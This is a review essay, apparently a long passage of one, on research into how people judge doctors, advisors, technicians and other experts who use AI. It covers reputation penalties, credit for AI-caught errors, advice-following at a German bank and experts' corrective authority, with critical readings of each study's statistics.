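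Coworkers may also suspect that AI users are avoiding responsibility. In *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, Wu and Jiao (2026) surveyed 375 people about a colleague. The more they thought the colleague worked with AI, the less they helped that person. Suspicions of laziness accounted for part of this link, and suspicions of avoiding responsibility accounted for more. Both suspicions were stronger when the colleague's tasks and the AI's were closely intertwined, perhaps because nobody could then tell who had done what. A survey can't show that the suspicions caused people to help less, although Wu and Jiao's scenario experiment gave similar results.

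No single cause explains how people judge experts who use AI, because a patient choosing a doctor, an employer setting a bonus and a coworker deciding whether to help care about different things. The patient cares mainly about skill, and the coworker may care more about whether the colleague will return the favour.

### When the work has already succeeded

The three explanations would matter less if a good result repaired the AI user's reputation. Few studies can test this, because most ask participants for their opinion of the user before anyone knows how the work turned out.

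Hudspeth's (2025) dissertation, *AI in the Workplace*, is one of the exceptions. In the experiment, 121 people with management experience played the director of a company and evaluated an employee who had started using AI to write product development plans. They first read articles that described AI as either reliable or unreliable, then learned that the client's sales had either far exceeded the $800,000 target or fallen well short of it.

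The managers divided responsibility for the result on a scale where 0 meant that it was entirely due to the AI and 100 meant that it was entirely due to the employee. They also rated the employee's performance out of 100:

| | Employee's share | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Success, AI thought reliable | 52 | 76 |
| Success, AI thought unreliable | 65 | 74 |
| Failure, AI thought reliable | 55 | 41 |
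| Failure, AI thought unreliable | 49 | 32 |

After a success, the employee got 12 points more credit if the managers had read that AI was unreliable, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). After a failure, what the managers had read made no significant difference to the employee's share. The effect of what they had read differed significantly between success and failure (p = 0.04).

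Discounting would produce this pattern of credit, because if the AI is unreliable, more of the success must be due to the employee. When the AI was unreliable, the managers also agreed more strongly that a successful employee had worked hard (6.13 versus 5.59 on a 7-point scale). They were told nothing different about the employee's effort, so they must have inferred the difference.

The lower effort rating suggests that the managers thought somewhat less of the employee's contribution. The employee's smaller share of the credit doesn't show this on its own, because the total was fixed and simply giving the AI more credit would have reduced the employee's share.

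However, the managers gave successful employees about the same performance rating whether or not they thought AI was reliable. They seem to have rewarded the result and formed a separate opinion about who had produced it. Hudspeth warns that this opinion could still affect promotions or later rewards, although the experiment didn't measure either. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* (2026) describes a worker whose managers came to assume that AI had done all his good work. He thinks this stalled a promotion. This is only one person's account, but it matches Hudspeth's concern.

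Every employee in Hudspeth's experiment used AI, so the experiment can't show whether a successful AI user gets less credit than someone who succeeded alone. The pay studies come closer to testing this. In an earlier version of that research, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues' *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), participants in some cases knew that the work had gone well. They still paid the AI user less and thought AI users deserved less credit.

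In a similar test by Almog, freelancers who returned for a second job rated other workers after seeing each worker's overall accuracy and how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The raters' own pay depended on how accurate their partner would be in the next job, and rating a worker higher made them more likely to be paired with that worker. They still penalised AI use. Following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong did.

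Discounting would explain this if the evaluators were judging unaided skill. Suppose two workers each got 80 of 100 images right, but one changed 10 answers to match the AI and the other changed 40. The second worker probably had fewer right answers before seeing the AI's suggestions. But both would have the AI again in the next job, so their final accuracy should have mattered much more than their accuracy without it. The evaluators may have confused who deserves credit with whom to hire.

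This confusion can make people less accurate. In Almog's main experiment, an HR specialist would help decide which workers to invite back. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. When their reliance was visible, workers switched in 26.2 per cent of cases instead of 30.5, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They spent longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. A doctor whose reliance on AI is visible to an evaluator might likewise ignore its correct diagnosis to look more independent.

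### Ways to keep one's reputation

In medicine, the best-supported way to reduce the penalty is to decide first and then use AI to check the decision. Similarly, workers in Kim and colleagues' studies recovered most of the lost pay when they kept creative control of the core task. Employment contracts that forbade pay cuts also helped, though they protect a worker's income without necessarily improving anyone's opinion of the worker.

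The type of task matters too. In a study by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, participants criticised people much less for handing AI practical tasks, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for handing it social ones (University of Kent, *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*). Everett explained that using AI for a social task can suggest that the person doesn't care about it. A doctor might therefore lose less respect for using AI to read a scan than for using it to write a condolence letter. But the engineers in Acar and colleagues' study marked programmers down for using AI to write code, so using it for practical tasks can also count against people.

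People who seem to understand AI may lose slightly less trust for using it. Zhang, Geng and Qi (2026), in *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, asked 406 Chinese students to think of a classmate who used AI. The more the classmate seemed to use it, the less students trusted them (r = −0.19) and the less competent students thought they were (r = −0.15). When students thought the classmate understood AI well, the direct link between use and trust disappeared, but the indirect links through lower perceived warmth and competence remained. These are correlations, so students might also have assumed that classmates they already thought weak relied more on AI.

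Telling evaluators that a worker has a good record doesn't seem to be enough to stop the worker from relying less on AI in front of them. Almog assured the HR specialists that all the workers had done well on the platform before, and told some workers about this reassurance. Those workers still relied on the AI less when the specialist could see their use of it.

A personal relationship may protect an expert's reputation more than a good record does. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* describes focus groups in which most patients said that their opinion of their own doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI. Some said they would think more highly of the doctor for keeping up with new technology, which is the reverse of the penalty in the adverts. The patients already knew their doctors, so learning that they used AI may have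 affected their opinions less. The patients were also predicting their own reactions, which people aren't always good at.

A coworker's success with AI can also earn respect, at least when others benefit from it. Wang (2026), in *Inspired or entitled?*, studied how employees reacted to a coworker's performance with AI, using an experiment with 240 employees and a field study of 360 employees and their supervisors. When employees depended on the coworker's output, better performance made them more likely to ask how the coworker had done it, and their own work improved. When they worked separately, the coworker's better performance was associated with a stronger feeling that they deserved rewards, and their work got worse. Wang didn't measure how expert the coworker seemed, but people usually ask for advice from someone they think can teach them something.

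### Will people get used to it?

The penalty may come mostly from people who don't use AI. In a hiring task described on the research poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), evaluators had a financial incentive to choose well. Those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. If this result holds generally, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI.

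The newest medical evidence doesn't fit that prediction. Reis and colleagues (2026) found that participants under 45 penalised doctors for using AI more than older participants did, on every measure except the desire for a second opinion. Younger people are probably more familiar with AI, and Reis and colleagues suggest that they may know more about its limitations. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and age is only a rough guide to familiarity. But participants overall were fairly positive about AI, so people can evidently like the technology and still think less of doctors who use it.

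Comparing the 2007 experiments with recent ones doesn't settle the matter, because the tools, the participants and the questions have all changed. Researchers would learn more by repeating the same ankle-fracture story every few years and asking participants how often they use AI.

Wang argues that AI use will reveal less about a worker as it becomes more common. If nearly every doctor uses AI, learning that a particular doctor uses it gives a patient no reason to think that doctor is worse than the others. Patients might then pay more attention to how well the doctor uses it.

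But as people get used to AI, they could penalize experts less for using it and also give them less credit for succeeding with it. The managers in Hudspeth's study gave successful employees less credit when they thought AI was reliable. If patients come to trust diagnostic AI, they may stop avoiding doctors who use it, but also stop being impressed when those doctors make the right diagnosis.

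## Who gets the credit when AI catches an expert's mistake?

The doctor in the imaginary case nearly made a mistake, but the patient never saw this. Suppose the patient had heard the doctor diagnose an infection and then heard the AI identify the inflammatory disease. The treatment and recovery would have been the same, but the patient would have learned that the doctor can be wrong and that the AI can catch the mistake.

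Researchers at Colorado State University ran two linked experiments to test whether the AI gains some of the trust that the doctor loses. Every participant saw a good final result. The researchers varied whether the expert made a mistake, and whether and how an AI checked the work. Every mistake was corrected, so the experiments can't show how people react when a mistake does lasting harm.

### Six routes to a valid schedule

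In the course-planning experiment, Kim and colleagues had 157 participants play Alex Morgan, an undergraduate choosing courses for the coming year. An advisor called Sophia Nguyen chats with Alex and works on a shared screen. Alex chooses some electives and morning or afternoon classes, and follows her instructions. Participants were epistemically dependent on the guidance, because their task was to follow it without checking the degree requirements themselves.

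In half of the versions, Nguyen fails to notice that one of the chosen courses is invalid. Each participant saw one of six versions, chosen at random:

| | Advisor makes no error | Advisor misses an invalid course |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | She produces a valid schedule alone | She corrects the schedule without AI |
| Automatic AI | The AI monitors the session and keeps confirming her choices | The AI flags the problem immediately, unasked |
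| Expert-invoked AI | She asks the AI to check, and it finds nothing wrong | She asks the AI to check, and it finds the problem |

The paper calls automatic AI "reactive" and expert-invoked AI "proactive", which is easy to get backwards. Between 22 and 29 people saw each version.

Afterwards, participants rated the advisor on the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) developed it in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* for people judging experts they come across online. In their first study, 237 people read an invented blog post by a scientist and rated him on pairs of opposite adjectives. The answers fell into three groups: expertise (such as competent–incompetent), integrity (such as honest–dishonest) and benevolence (such as considerate–inconsiderate).

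Many of these adjectives don't suit software, so Kim and colleagues compared trust in the advisor, the AI and the two as a team using three simpler statements, such as "I can trust the information presented by the advisor." They adapted the statements from *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* (Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter, 2024), in which 1,183 people imagined medical consultations. Participants preferred a doctor alone, followed by a doctor with AI, then a chatbot alone. But the imaginary consultations had no errors or outcomes, so the study couldn't test whether people trust an AI more after it catches a mistake.

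### The advisor lost trust and the AI gained none

The AI had that chance in the advising experiment. Participants trusted the advisor less if she had made an error, but their trust in the AI didn't change significantly on any of the three statements. Trust in the team fell slightly on two of them.

Whether the advisor had made an error accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in participants' willingness to use her again, 13 per cent of the variation in ratings of her expertise and 12 per cent in a general trust rating out of 100. It accounted for less of the variation in ratings of her integrity (6 per cent) and benevolence (4 per cent).

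The effect on integrity is odd, since overlooking an invalid course isn't dishonest, but the inventory's scales overlap. In another of Hendriks and colleagues' studies, 137 people rated imaginary writers of a neurology blog post. They rated a third-semester medical student well below a professor for expertise (3.80 versus 6.37 out of 7), but also somewhat lower for integrity (4.62 versus 4.99), although neither description mentioned honesty. The benevolence scale also includes the pair responsible–irresponsible, and people might fairly rate a careless advisor as less responsible.

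When the advisor had made an error, participants also differed more in their ratings of her expertise, their general trust and their willingness to return. Some people seem to have forgiven the mistake easily while others held it against her.

### Did the AI soften the blow?

The advisor seems to have lost less when AI was involved. These are the average ratings of how likely participants were to use her again, out of 7:

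| | No error | Corrected error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Automatic AI | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |
| Expert-invoked AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |

The drop was 1.25 standard deviations without AI and 0.80 when the expert invoked the AI. When the AI ran automatically, the drop was about 0.4 and not statistically significant.

AI might protect the advisor because a student who returns to her will presumably get the AI's checks again, so her next mistake is less likely to matter. Kim and colleagues predicted this protection, especially from automatic AI. But the drops did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, including willingness to return.

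By a rough calculation from the published figures, the drop without AI was 1.36 points bigger than the drop with automatic AI, give or take about 1.2 points. That range just excludes zero, but this is the largest of three possible comparisons, and adjusting for that widens the range enough to include zero. With groups this small, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two drops only if it was at least about 1.7 points, which is nearly as much as the advisor lost in total without AI. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a useful amount of protection.

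The apparent protection also comes partly from the error-free versions, in which participants were 0.43 points less willing to return to an advisor with automatic AI than to one without AI. This difference accounts for nearly a third of the 1.36 points. People don't usually call it protection when an advisor's reputation falls less because it started lower.

Kim and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. But they did this only for trust ratings in the versions with AI, so the results compare automatic AI with expert-invoked AI. The results can't show whether an advisor with AI is better protected than one without it, and they don't cover willingness to return.

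Another complication is that in the comparison without AI, the advisor corrects her own mistake, which could be a sign of care. *No harm in being self-corrective*, which used the same inventory, found that researchers seemed more trustworthy when they criticised their own work and said they intended to do better. Nguyen got no such benefit, perhaps because fixing a slip during an appointment differs from choosing to reconsider one's past work.

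### What changed as the study grew

An earlier version of the advising study supported a different conclusion. It had 77 participants and five conditions, but no condition in which an advisor without AI made an error. The lowest ratings went to the advisor who missed a problem and then asked the AI to check. Participants rated her expertise 4.99, compared with 5.58 for an advisor whose mistake was caught by automatic AI and 6.36 for one who had no AI and made no error.

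Kim and colleagues suggested that asking the AI for help after an error makes the advisor look incompetent, whereas automatic AI fixes the error without drawing attention to her judgement. They recommended designs that use automatic AI. But no direct comparison between errors corrected on request and errors corrected automatically was statistically significant, and because of the missing condition, they couldn't tell how much of the penalty came from asking the AI rather than from the error itself.

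The larger study added a condition in which the advisor made an error without any AI, and people were least willing, on average, to return to that advisor. Asking the AI therefore can't be the main reason advisors lose trust after an error. The difference in willingness to return between errors caught by automatic AI and errors caught by AI the expert invoked was also smaller, at 0.43 points compared with 0.58 in the smaller study. The larger study also found significant effects of errors on perceived integrity and benevolence, which the smaller study hadn't detected.

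The two versions probably aren't independent tests. The first describes its 77 participants as those who had finished "at the time of analysis", so the later sample most likely includes them.

### A technician with a reference book

Course planning has fairly low stakes, so Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with the scan for blood clots. The 166 participants watched the scan as if they were the patient. The technician had to produce images clear enough for a specialist to interpret later. Participants never heard a diagnosis, so they were judging how well the technician carried out the scan.

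The scan has two checkpoints. In half of the versions, the technician makes a mistake at both, either losing track of the vein or producing a poor image, and then redoes that part of the scan. The automatic AI confirms that the scan is satisfactory or points out the error in a synthesised voice. The expert-invoked AI does the same, but only when the technician asks. A technician without AI compares the scan with examples in a reference book to spot and correct any mistake.

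Average ratings out of 7 were:

| | Expertise, no errors | Expertise, corrected errors | Would use again, no errors | Would use again, corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference book, no AI | 4.78 | 4.43 | 4.59 | 4.07 |
| Automatic AI | 6.17 | 5.26 | 6.21 | 4.86 |
| Expert-invoked AI | 5.41 | 4.57 | 4.67 | 4.26 |

Kim and colleagues combined the scan results with the advising data, for a total of 323 people. Errors again made the expert look worse, lowering all eight measures of how people saw the expert. Average ratings of expertise fell from 5.81 to 5.05, and willingness to return fell from 5.64 to 4.63. The size of the penalty did not differ significantly between the two settings, though that doesn't prove it was the same. Trust in the AI again did not change significantly.

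The apparent protection from automatic AI did not recur in the scan study. Willingness to return fell by 1.35 points with automatic AI, which had previously shown the smallest drop, compared with 0.41 with expert-invoked AI and 0.52 with the reference book. The technician with automatic AI still had the highest rating after making mistakes, but had started from a much higher one. The combined evidence gives little reason to think that automatic AI reduces the effect of an error on willingness to return.

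Automatic AI did, however, make the technician seem more expert overall. Averaged over the versions with and without errors, attributed expertise was 5.71 with automatic AI, 4.61 with a reference book and no AI, and 4.99 with expert-invoked AI. The rating with automatic AI was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. In the advising study, the corresponding averages were 5.73, 5.87 and 5.67, with no significant differences. The contrast between the two studies was significant, even after correcting for the number of measures tested.

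Kim and colleagues interpret the scan result as a boost from automatic AI, not a penalty for asking for help. The few written comments from participants, which Kim and colleagues treat as anecdotes, suggest why people might view the two kinds of AI differently. Some thought a technician who asked the AI seemed unsure, inexperienced or dependent, while others described automatic AI as a safeguard.

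*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how patients' trust depends on the kind of AI support a doctor gets and when the doctor gets it. Kim and colleagues cite it as evidence that the type and timing of support can affect how people see the doctor.

### Was it the AI or the book?

The reference book may explain much of the supposed boost. The advisor without AI simply did her job, but the technician without AI stopped twice to look at examples of satisfactory scans in it. Patients might expect someone who scans legs for a living to know what a good scan looks like. If so, the book made the technician look inexpert and automatic AI look good by comparison.

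The averages fit this explanation. Experts with automatic AI scored almost the same in the two studies, 5.73 and 5.71. Ratings differed most for experts without AI, at 5.87 for the advisor and 4.61 for the technician. In the scan study, the technician who used the book and made no mistakes was rated lower on expertise, on average, than the technician who made two mistakes with automatic AI (4.78 versus 5.26). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it would be strange if looking at a book hurt a technician's rating as much as making two mistakes.

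The low rating for expert-invoked AI could also be due to the technician visibly stopping to get help. The technician with the book stopped too, but the one with automatic AI kept working until the AI issued an alert. If patients simply dislike seeing a technician stop for help, automatic AI would get the highest rating without improving the technician's reputation.

This explanation has problems too. People may consider technicians less expert than academic advisors, in which case automatic AI really did raise the technician's standing. In the advising study, the advisor who asked the AI scored only 0.2 points lower than the one who worked alone, and the difference wasn't significant. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which asking for advice made people seem more competent. A technician who completed the scan without consulting anything would have been a better comparison,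 but neither study included one.

### After a clean success

The overall averages combine versions in which the AI corrects the expert's mistake, and so changes the outcome, with versions in which the expert makes no mistakes and the AI only confirms good work. The error-free versions therefore show whether involving AI changes an expert's standing when the expert would have succeeded anyway.

In the advising study, willingness to return was 6.36 without AI, 5.93 with automatic AI and 6.10 with expert-invoked AI. These differences weren't significant. The lower scores with AI are consistent with the general penalty for using it, but the study was too small to detect a penalty of that size reliably.

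The first version of the study gave weak evidence of the same effect. Error-free advisors scored 6.36 for expertise without AI and 6.01 with either kind of AI. Kim and colleagues suggested that people are less sure how much credit to give an advisor who uses AI, because the competence they see could also come from the AI. Their explanation is an example of the discounting principle. But only 11 people saw the advisor succeed without AI, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

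The scan study had the opposite result. After an error-free scan, willingness to return was higher with automatic AI (6.21) than with expert-invoked AI (4.67) or the book (4.59). General trust in the technician was also higher with automatic AI, at 86 out of 100, compared with about 70 in the other two versions.

Kim and colleagues explored the reuse ratings with a model that treats the seven answers as ordered categories. They compared the three versions of AI involvement in pairs, separately for each setting and for work with and without errors. Only two of the 12 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and both favoured automatic AI after an error-free scan. The odds of giving the technician a higher rating with automatic AI were about 7.8 times the odds with the book and 6.6 times the odds with expert-invoked AI. These estimates are imprecise, with an interval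 of 2.8 to 21 for the first.

These results are exploratory. The main analysis tested whether the effect of AI on reuse depended on both the setting and the presence of errors, and the result just missed significance (p = 0.054). It was significant in several alternative analyses. The same two comparisons also held up under three different methods, which makes a statistical fluke less likely but doesn't solve the problem of the book.

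After an error-free scan with automatic AI, participants were more willing to use the technician again (6.21) than the AI (5.32) or the two together (5.54). These ratings don't fit well with the idea that participants would return to the technician because the AI would be there too. If the AI had been the main reason, the team should have scored at least as high as the technician.

Perhaps the AI's approval made the technician seem more expert. A patient can't judge an ultrasound image, but can hear a second source confirm twice that it is satisfactory. With the book, only the technician vouches for the work. With expert-invoked AI, the technician gets the same confirmation but has to ask for it, which might cancel some of the benefit. This would explain why the technician's perceived expertise after an error-free scan was lowest with the book, higher with expert-invoked AI and highest with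 automatic AI. It would also mean that a human can get more credit for a success because an AI checked it, even though the AI changed nothing. In the advising study, the advisor without AI already scored close to the maximum, so there was little room for such an effect.

Participants disagreed sharply about technicians who asked the AI to check an error-free scan. Of 27 people, 7 rated their willingness to return at 1 or 2 and 14 rated it at 6 or 7, so the average of 4.67 describes few of them. Some participants commented that deliberate checking seemed cautious or conscientious, which might explain part of the split. A technician who says "I always double-check at this point" might therefore make a better impression than one who only asks the AI whether the scan is right. Kim and colleagues recommend presenting such checks as routine, but they haven't tested the wording.

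One participant suggested showing the AI's alerts only to the technician, who could then present the process as a routine check. Kim and colleagues say that a clinic might tell patients that AI is involved without showing them whether the technician consulted it or it gave an alert unprompted. This could protect a good technician from unfair judgement, but patients would find it harder to tell who had caught a mistake and might not notice if a technician regularly needed correction.

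### Does responsibility stay with the human?

In the advising paper, Kim and colleagues conclude that people still hold the human expert responsible even when AI visibly shapes the result. That is plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not ask participants in either experiment who was responsible. They acknowledge that they inferred this from ratings of trust.

Some questions in the inventory come close to measuring credit. One is about the advisor's "sense of responsibility" toward the student's academic goals, which describes her character rather than her part in the result. Another, about how much she helped or hindered the scheduling, is closer to a question about causal responsibility. But there was no matching question about the AI, and Kim and colleagues averaged this one with six questions about the advisor's competence. Hendriks and colleagues had dropped it from the final version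 of their inventory because it didn't clearly belong to the expertise scale.

People can easily credit something for a rescue without trusting it more afterward. Suppose a smoke alarm wakes a family in time to escape a fire. They will say the alarm saved their lives, but they may not trust it more than they did the night before, because they already expected it to work. Similarly, a student could think the AI deserved all the credit for rescuing the schedule and still give it the same trust rating as a student whose advisor made no mistake would.

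The pattern of trust could also arise even if participants had no view about who was responsible. A mistake is evidence about the advisor's ability, so participants had reason to trust her less. The AI was right in every version, whether it confirmed the advisor's work or corrected it, so they had much less reason to change their opinion of it.

They did have some reason to trust it more, though. Suppose a student thinks the AI is equally likely to catch every error or to approve everything. The student learns nothing about the AI when it approves a valid schedule, because both kinds would do that. But if it catches a real error, the student can rule out the kind that approves everything. Catching a real error should therefore raise trust in the AI, unless people already assumed that it worked or couldn't tell that the error was real.

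Both exceptions may apply. The instructions described the AI as overseeing the advisor, so participants had little reason to suspect that it approved everything. They also lacked the knowledge to confirm that the course was invalid, although the advisor's acceptance of the correction was a strong hint. Kim and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people had little basis for judging the AI because it didn't indicate how confident it was.

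In the scan study, participants rated the AI as slightly more trustworthy when it caught errors than when it confirmed good work, by 0.22 points for automatic AI and 0.44 for expert-invoked AI. The difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues added the advising data, so the advisees must have trusted the AI slightly less when it caught errors. None of these differences was significant. The researchers also never tested whether errors affected trust in the expert more than trust in the AI. They found a significant effect on trust in the expert but not on trust in the AI, which doesn't show that the two effects differ, as they point out in the scan paper.

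The AI never made a mistake in the experiments, such as rejecting a valid course or missing a bad scan, so the results can't show that trust in AI is stable in general. If participants had seen it make such mistakes, they might have trusted it less and given the expert more credit for knowing when to ignore it. Even then, we wouldn't know whether they would accept the expert's right to overrule it.

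Researchers who asked people directly about responsibility found better evidence that it stays with the human. For example, Nyilasy and colleagues did this in loan experiments about mistakes, and in Leib and colleagues' study, the decision-maker kept most of the responsibility for a generous choice.

The driving study by Longin and colleagues more closely resembles a rescue. The driver, Alex, hasn't made an obvious mistake, but the AI detects a problem in time for a human to act on it, much as it does in the advising study. Observers in the driving study held the AI and Alex about equally responsible for the escape. If Kim and colleagues had asked who was responsible for the valid schedule, many of their participants might have named the AI too.

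## Does credit for past success decide who is trusted and who may overrule whom?

If the AI ranks the right disease first for a whole year and patients and colleagues give it most of the credit, they might start to see it as the better diagnostician and follow its advice more readily. Eventually, they might not take a doctor's doubts about one of its rankings seriously, and the doctor would have lost the authority to correct the AI. If the doctor had received the credit instead, people might let the doctor dismiss the AI's warnings, including the correct ones.

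In this chain, people credit a success to one party, judge that party more expert, follow its advice more, and accept fewer corrections from the other party. None of the studies described here measures the whole chain. Most measure a single step, often with people who have seen no past successes.

Two findings give reason to doubt that each step leads to the next. In the course-planning experiment, people didn't trust the AI significantly more after it had corrected the advisor's mistake. In Hudspeth's study, managers' performance ratings hardly depended on how much of a success they credited to the AI.

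Questioning advice, overruling it and correcting it are different powers. A patient can refuse a treatment without being able to say what is wrong with it. A nurse can stop a surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong leg, even though the surgeon is much better at surgery. Who may correct whom depends partly on people's roles and on what they can see, so an AI could gain a reputation for expertise without anyone losing the right to object to its advice.

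### Whose advice do people follow?

The most realistic evidence on following advice comes from customers of a large German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers follow an AI's investment advice more when a banker has the final say over it. The investments were personal loans, and the AI predicted which borrowers would default. Twenty-seven bankers reviewed some of these loans with the AI's risk assessments and made their own final recommendations. They departed from the AI's recommendation about 30 per cent of the time, which did not significantly change average accuracy.

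The researchers then recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the choices of 130. For each of ten loans, customers could invest €100 or keep it. They decided, saw advice and decided again. The researchers paid at least a tenth of them, chosen by lottery, according to one of their decisions. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second, but the researchers told them only about the banker.

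Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with an AI than when it came from the AI alone. Their final payoffs were an estimated 44.92 per cent higher. This estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff, which gives a lot of weight to investments that returned very little, so it doesn't mean the average customer earned 45 per cent more euros. The benefit came mainly from the riskier loans.

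The AI and the bankers didn't always give the same advice, which complicates the comparison. But on the four loans where they gave identical recommendations and risk ratings, customers still followed the advice more often when a banker was involved (79 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent without one).

These customers knew the AI's accuracy but had seen no past successes they could credit to the banker, so the banker's influence must have come from something else. Customers followed the banker working with an AI about as often as the banker who seemed to be working alone, which suggests that they weren't simply expecting two advisors to be better than one.

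In an online follow-up experiment, 87 people considered the same loans. This time, everyone got identical advice and learned that it was right about 70 per cent of the time. They again followed it more when a banker was involved, by about 7 points. Before learning who their advisor was, they had guessed that an AI would be right about 70 per cent of the time and a banker less often. They were therefore more willing to follow the AI's advice when it came through someone they had expected to be less accurate than the AI.

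Yang and colleagues think the reason is emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the advisor. A banker's involvement increased this feeling most among people who had been unsure of their own decisions. They found no such pattern for trust in the advisor's competence, or for the sense that the advisor shared responsibility. Answers to the competence questions correlated weakly with one another, so the experiment might have missed an effect. But the results suggest that people can follow advice more without judging its source to be more expert.

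The bank gave each customer a single recommendation. Someone who sees an expert and then asks a chatbot has to weigh two. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyse this situation with a mathematical model. In the model, the client averages their own initial guess, the expert's advice and the AI's advice, weighting each by how precise it seems. If the client's guess has a weight of 1, the expert's advice r_E and the AI's advice r_P, the expert's share of the decision is

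r_E / (1 + r_E + r_P)

Suppose the expert's advice has a weight of 4. Without an AI, the expert's share is 4/5, or 80 per cent. If the AI's advice also has a weight of 4, the expert's share falls to 44 per cent. If a series of successes then raises the AI's weight to 15, the expert's share falls to 20 per cent, even though the client thinks as highly of the expert as before.

An expert who loses influence in this way may be tempted to exaggerate, which would make their advice less honest. Suppose a financial planner thinks a client should save $500 a month, but knows that the client's chatbot will suggest $700. If the client has no view of their own and trusts both sources equally, the planner can get them to save $500 by recommending $300. But if the client never asks the chatbot, they will save only $300. The planner therefore has the most trouble when some clients consult a chatbot and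 others don't. This is only theory, and it assumes the expert can predict the chatbot's advice and knows how much the client trusts it.

### Learning from a series of results

Six longitudinal studies of corporate credit ratings, summarised in the Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, provide better evidence that results change whom people follow. Over 30 rounds, participants estimated a company's rating, saw an AI's advice and chose whether to adjust their estimate. They also saw how accurate they and the AI had been.

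Over three sessions, participants' first estimates, made before they saw the AI's advice, moved closer to the AI's. Participants also relied more on the advice and became more accurate. But they never deferred to the AI completely, and most gave a final answer between their own first estimate and the AI's.

Besides considering the AI's record, participants seem to have checked whether its advice made sense in each case. In some rounds, they also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when its advice was close to that score, and went back to their own intuition when the two conflicted.

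These studies measured accuracy and reliance, so they can't show whether participants gave the AI credit for good results. The feedback also covered both good and bad estimates. Participants' first estimates moved towards the AI's, but they may have learned either how to rate companies or how to guess the AI's estimates.

Either kind of learning can make the AI's mistakes harder to catch. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the doctor catches 6 of the AI's 10 mistakes. If the doctor learns to diagnose exactly as the AI does, the doctor's own score rises from 80 to 90, but the pair's score falls from 96 to 90 because both now make the same 10 mistakes. The doctor still has the authority to overrule the AI but no longer sees a reason to. Participants in the credit-rating studies matched the AI much less closely than this, and their accuracy improved.

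They also had clear feedback, which many professionals don't get. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, by contrast, a single score reflected many decisions. The AI that advised on defence recommended sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players did better when they sent them later and more gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game and left their defence unchanged, and they were more likely to keep attacking early after a good one.

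Success can therefore keep people from questioning bad advice. The game made this especially likely because the researchers used poorly trained AIs in the easiest games, where scores tended to be highest. A player who credited the AIs with those wins would have trusted the poorly trained ones most.

However, Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from changes in the players' strategy. A player who keeps the same strategy after a win may simply see no reason to change it, without crediting anyone for the win. Someone who holds back aircraft after a heavy loss may be acting out of caution, without believing that the early attack caused the loss.

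### Experts who have lost the power to overrule

An AI doesn't need a record of success before managers give it the final word. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studied a bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In each, managers had introduced an AI to make decisions that experts used to make. The bank expected more consistent decisions and fewer defaults. The experts could not easily overrule the AI, but they still had to explain its decisions to clients.

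Mayer and colleagues define expert authority as the right to issue decisions with the expectation that clients will accept them. This differs from corrective authority, since a loan consultant may persuade every customer to accept a rejection without the power to reverse it.

The bank's loan consultants fared worst. Their AI gave a short list of reasons for each rejection, but the consultants often found these baffling. They hid the list and offered more familiar reasons, such as a poor credit history. When one customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be a negative entry he didn't know about. Customers rarely argued, because they assumed the consultant knew best. Some considered trying another bank. The consultants seldom saw the same customer twice, so they had little chance to learn that their explanations were unconvincing.

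The customers deferred to a consultant who had neither made nor understood the decision, which is a troubling example of epistemic dependence. If the AI had used the wrong income figure for a customer, that customer might have been the only person able to notice, but the consultant's invented explanation would have hidden the mistake.

The seed sorters at the plant-breeding company also began by making up explanations. When asked why the machine had rejected a batch, they would mention the seeds' colour without knowing whether it had affected the decision. But they worked with the same supply chain managers every week, and the managers kept asking for more detail. The sorters studied the machine's images, learned which patterns might mean slow or uneven growth, and began to explain them at weekly meetings. Managers came to depend on these explanations when deciding where to send seed and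 how to answer complaints.

One sorter described something very close to the first two steps of the chain, crediting the machine with the success and judging it more expert than himself. He sometimes disagreed when the machine rejected seeds, but buyers then told him the results were good. He concluded that "the model does it much better than I do".

But the sorters' standing with managers rose, because they had become experts at interpreting the machine. They also became responsible for checking the models when buyers complained, which gave them back some authority to make corrections. An AI and a human expert can both gain standing from the same successes if people value them for different tasks.

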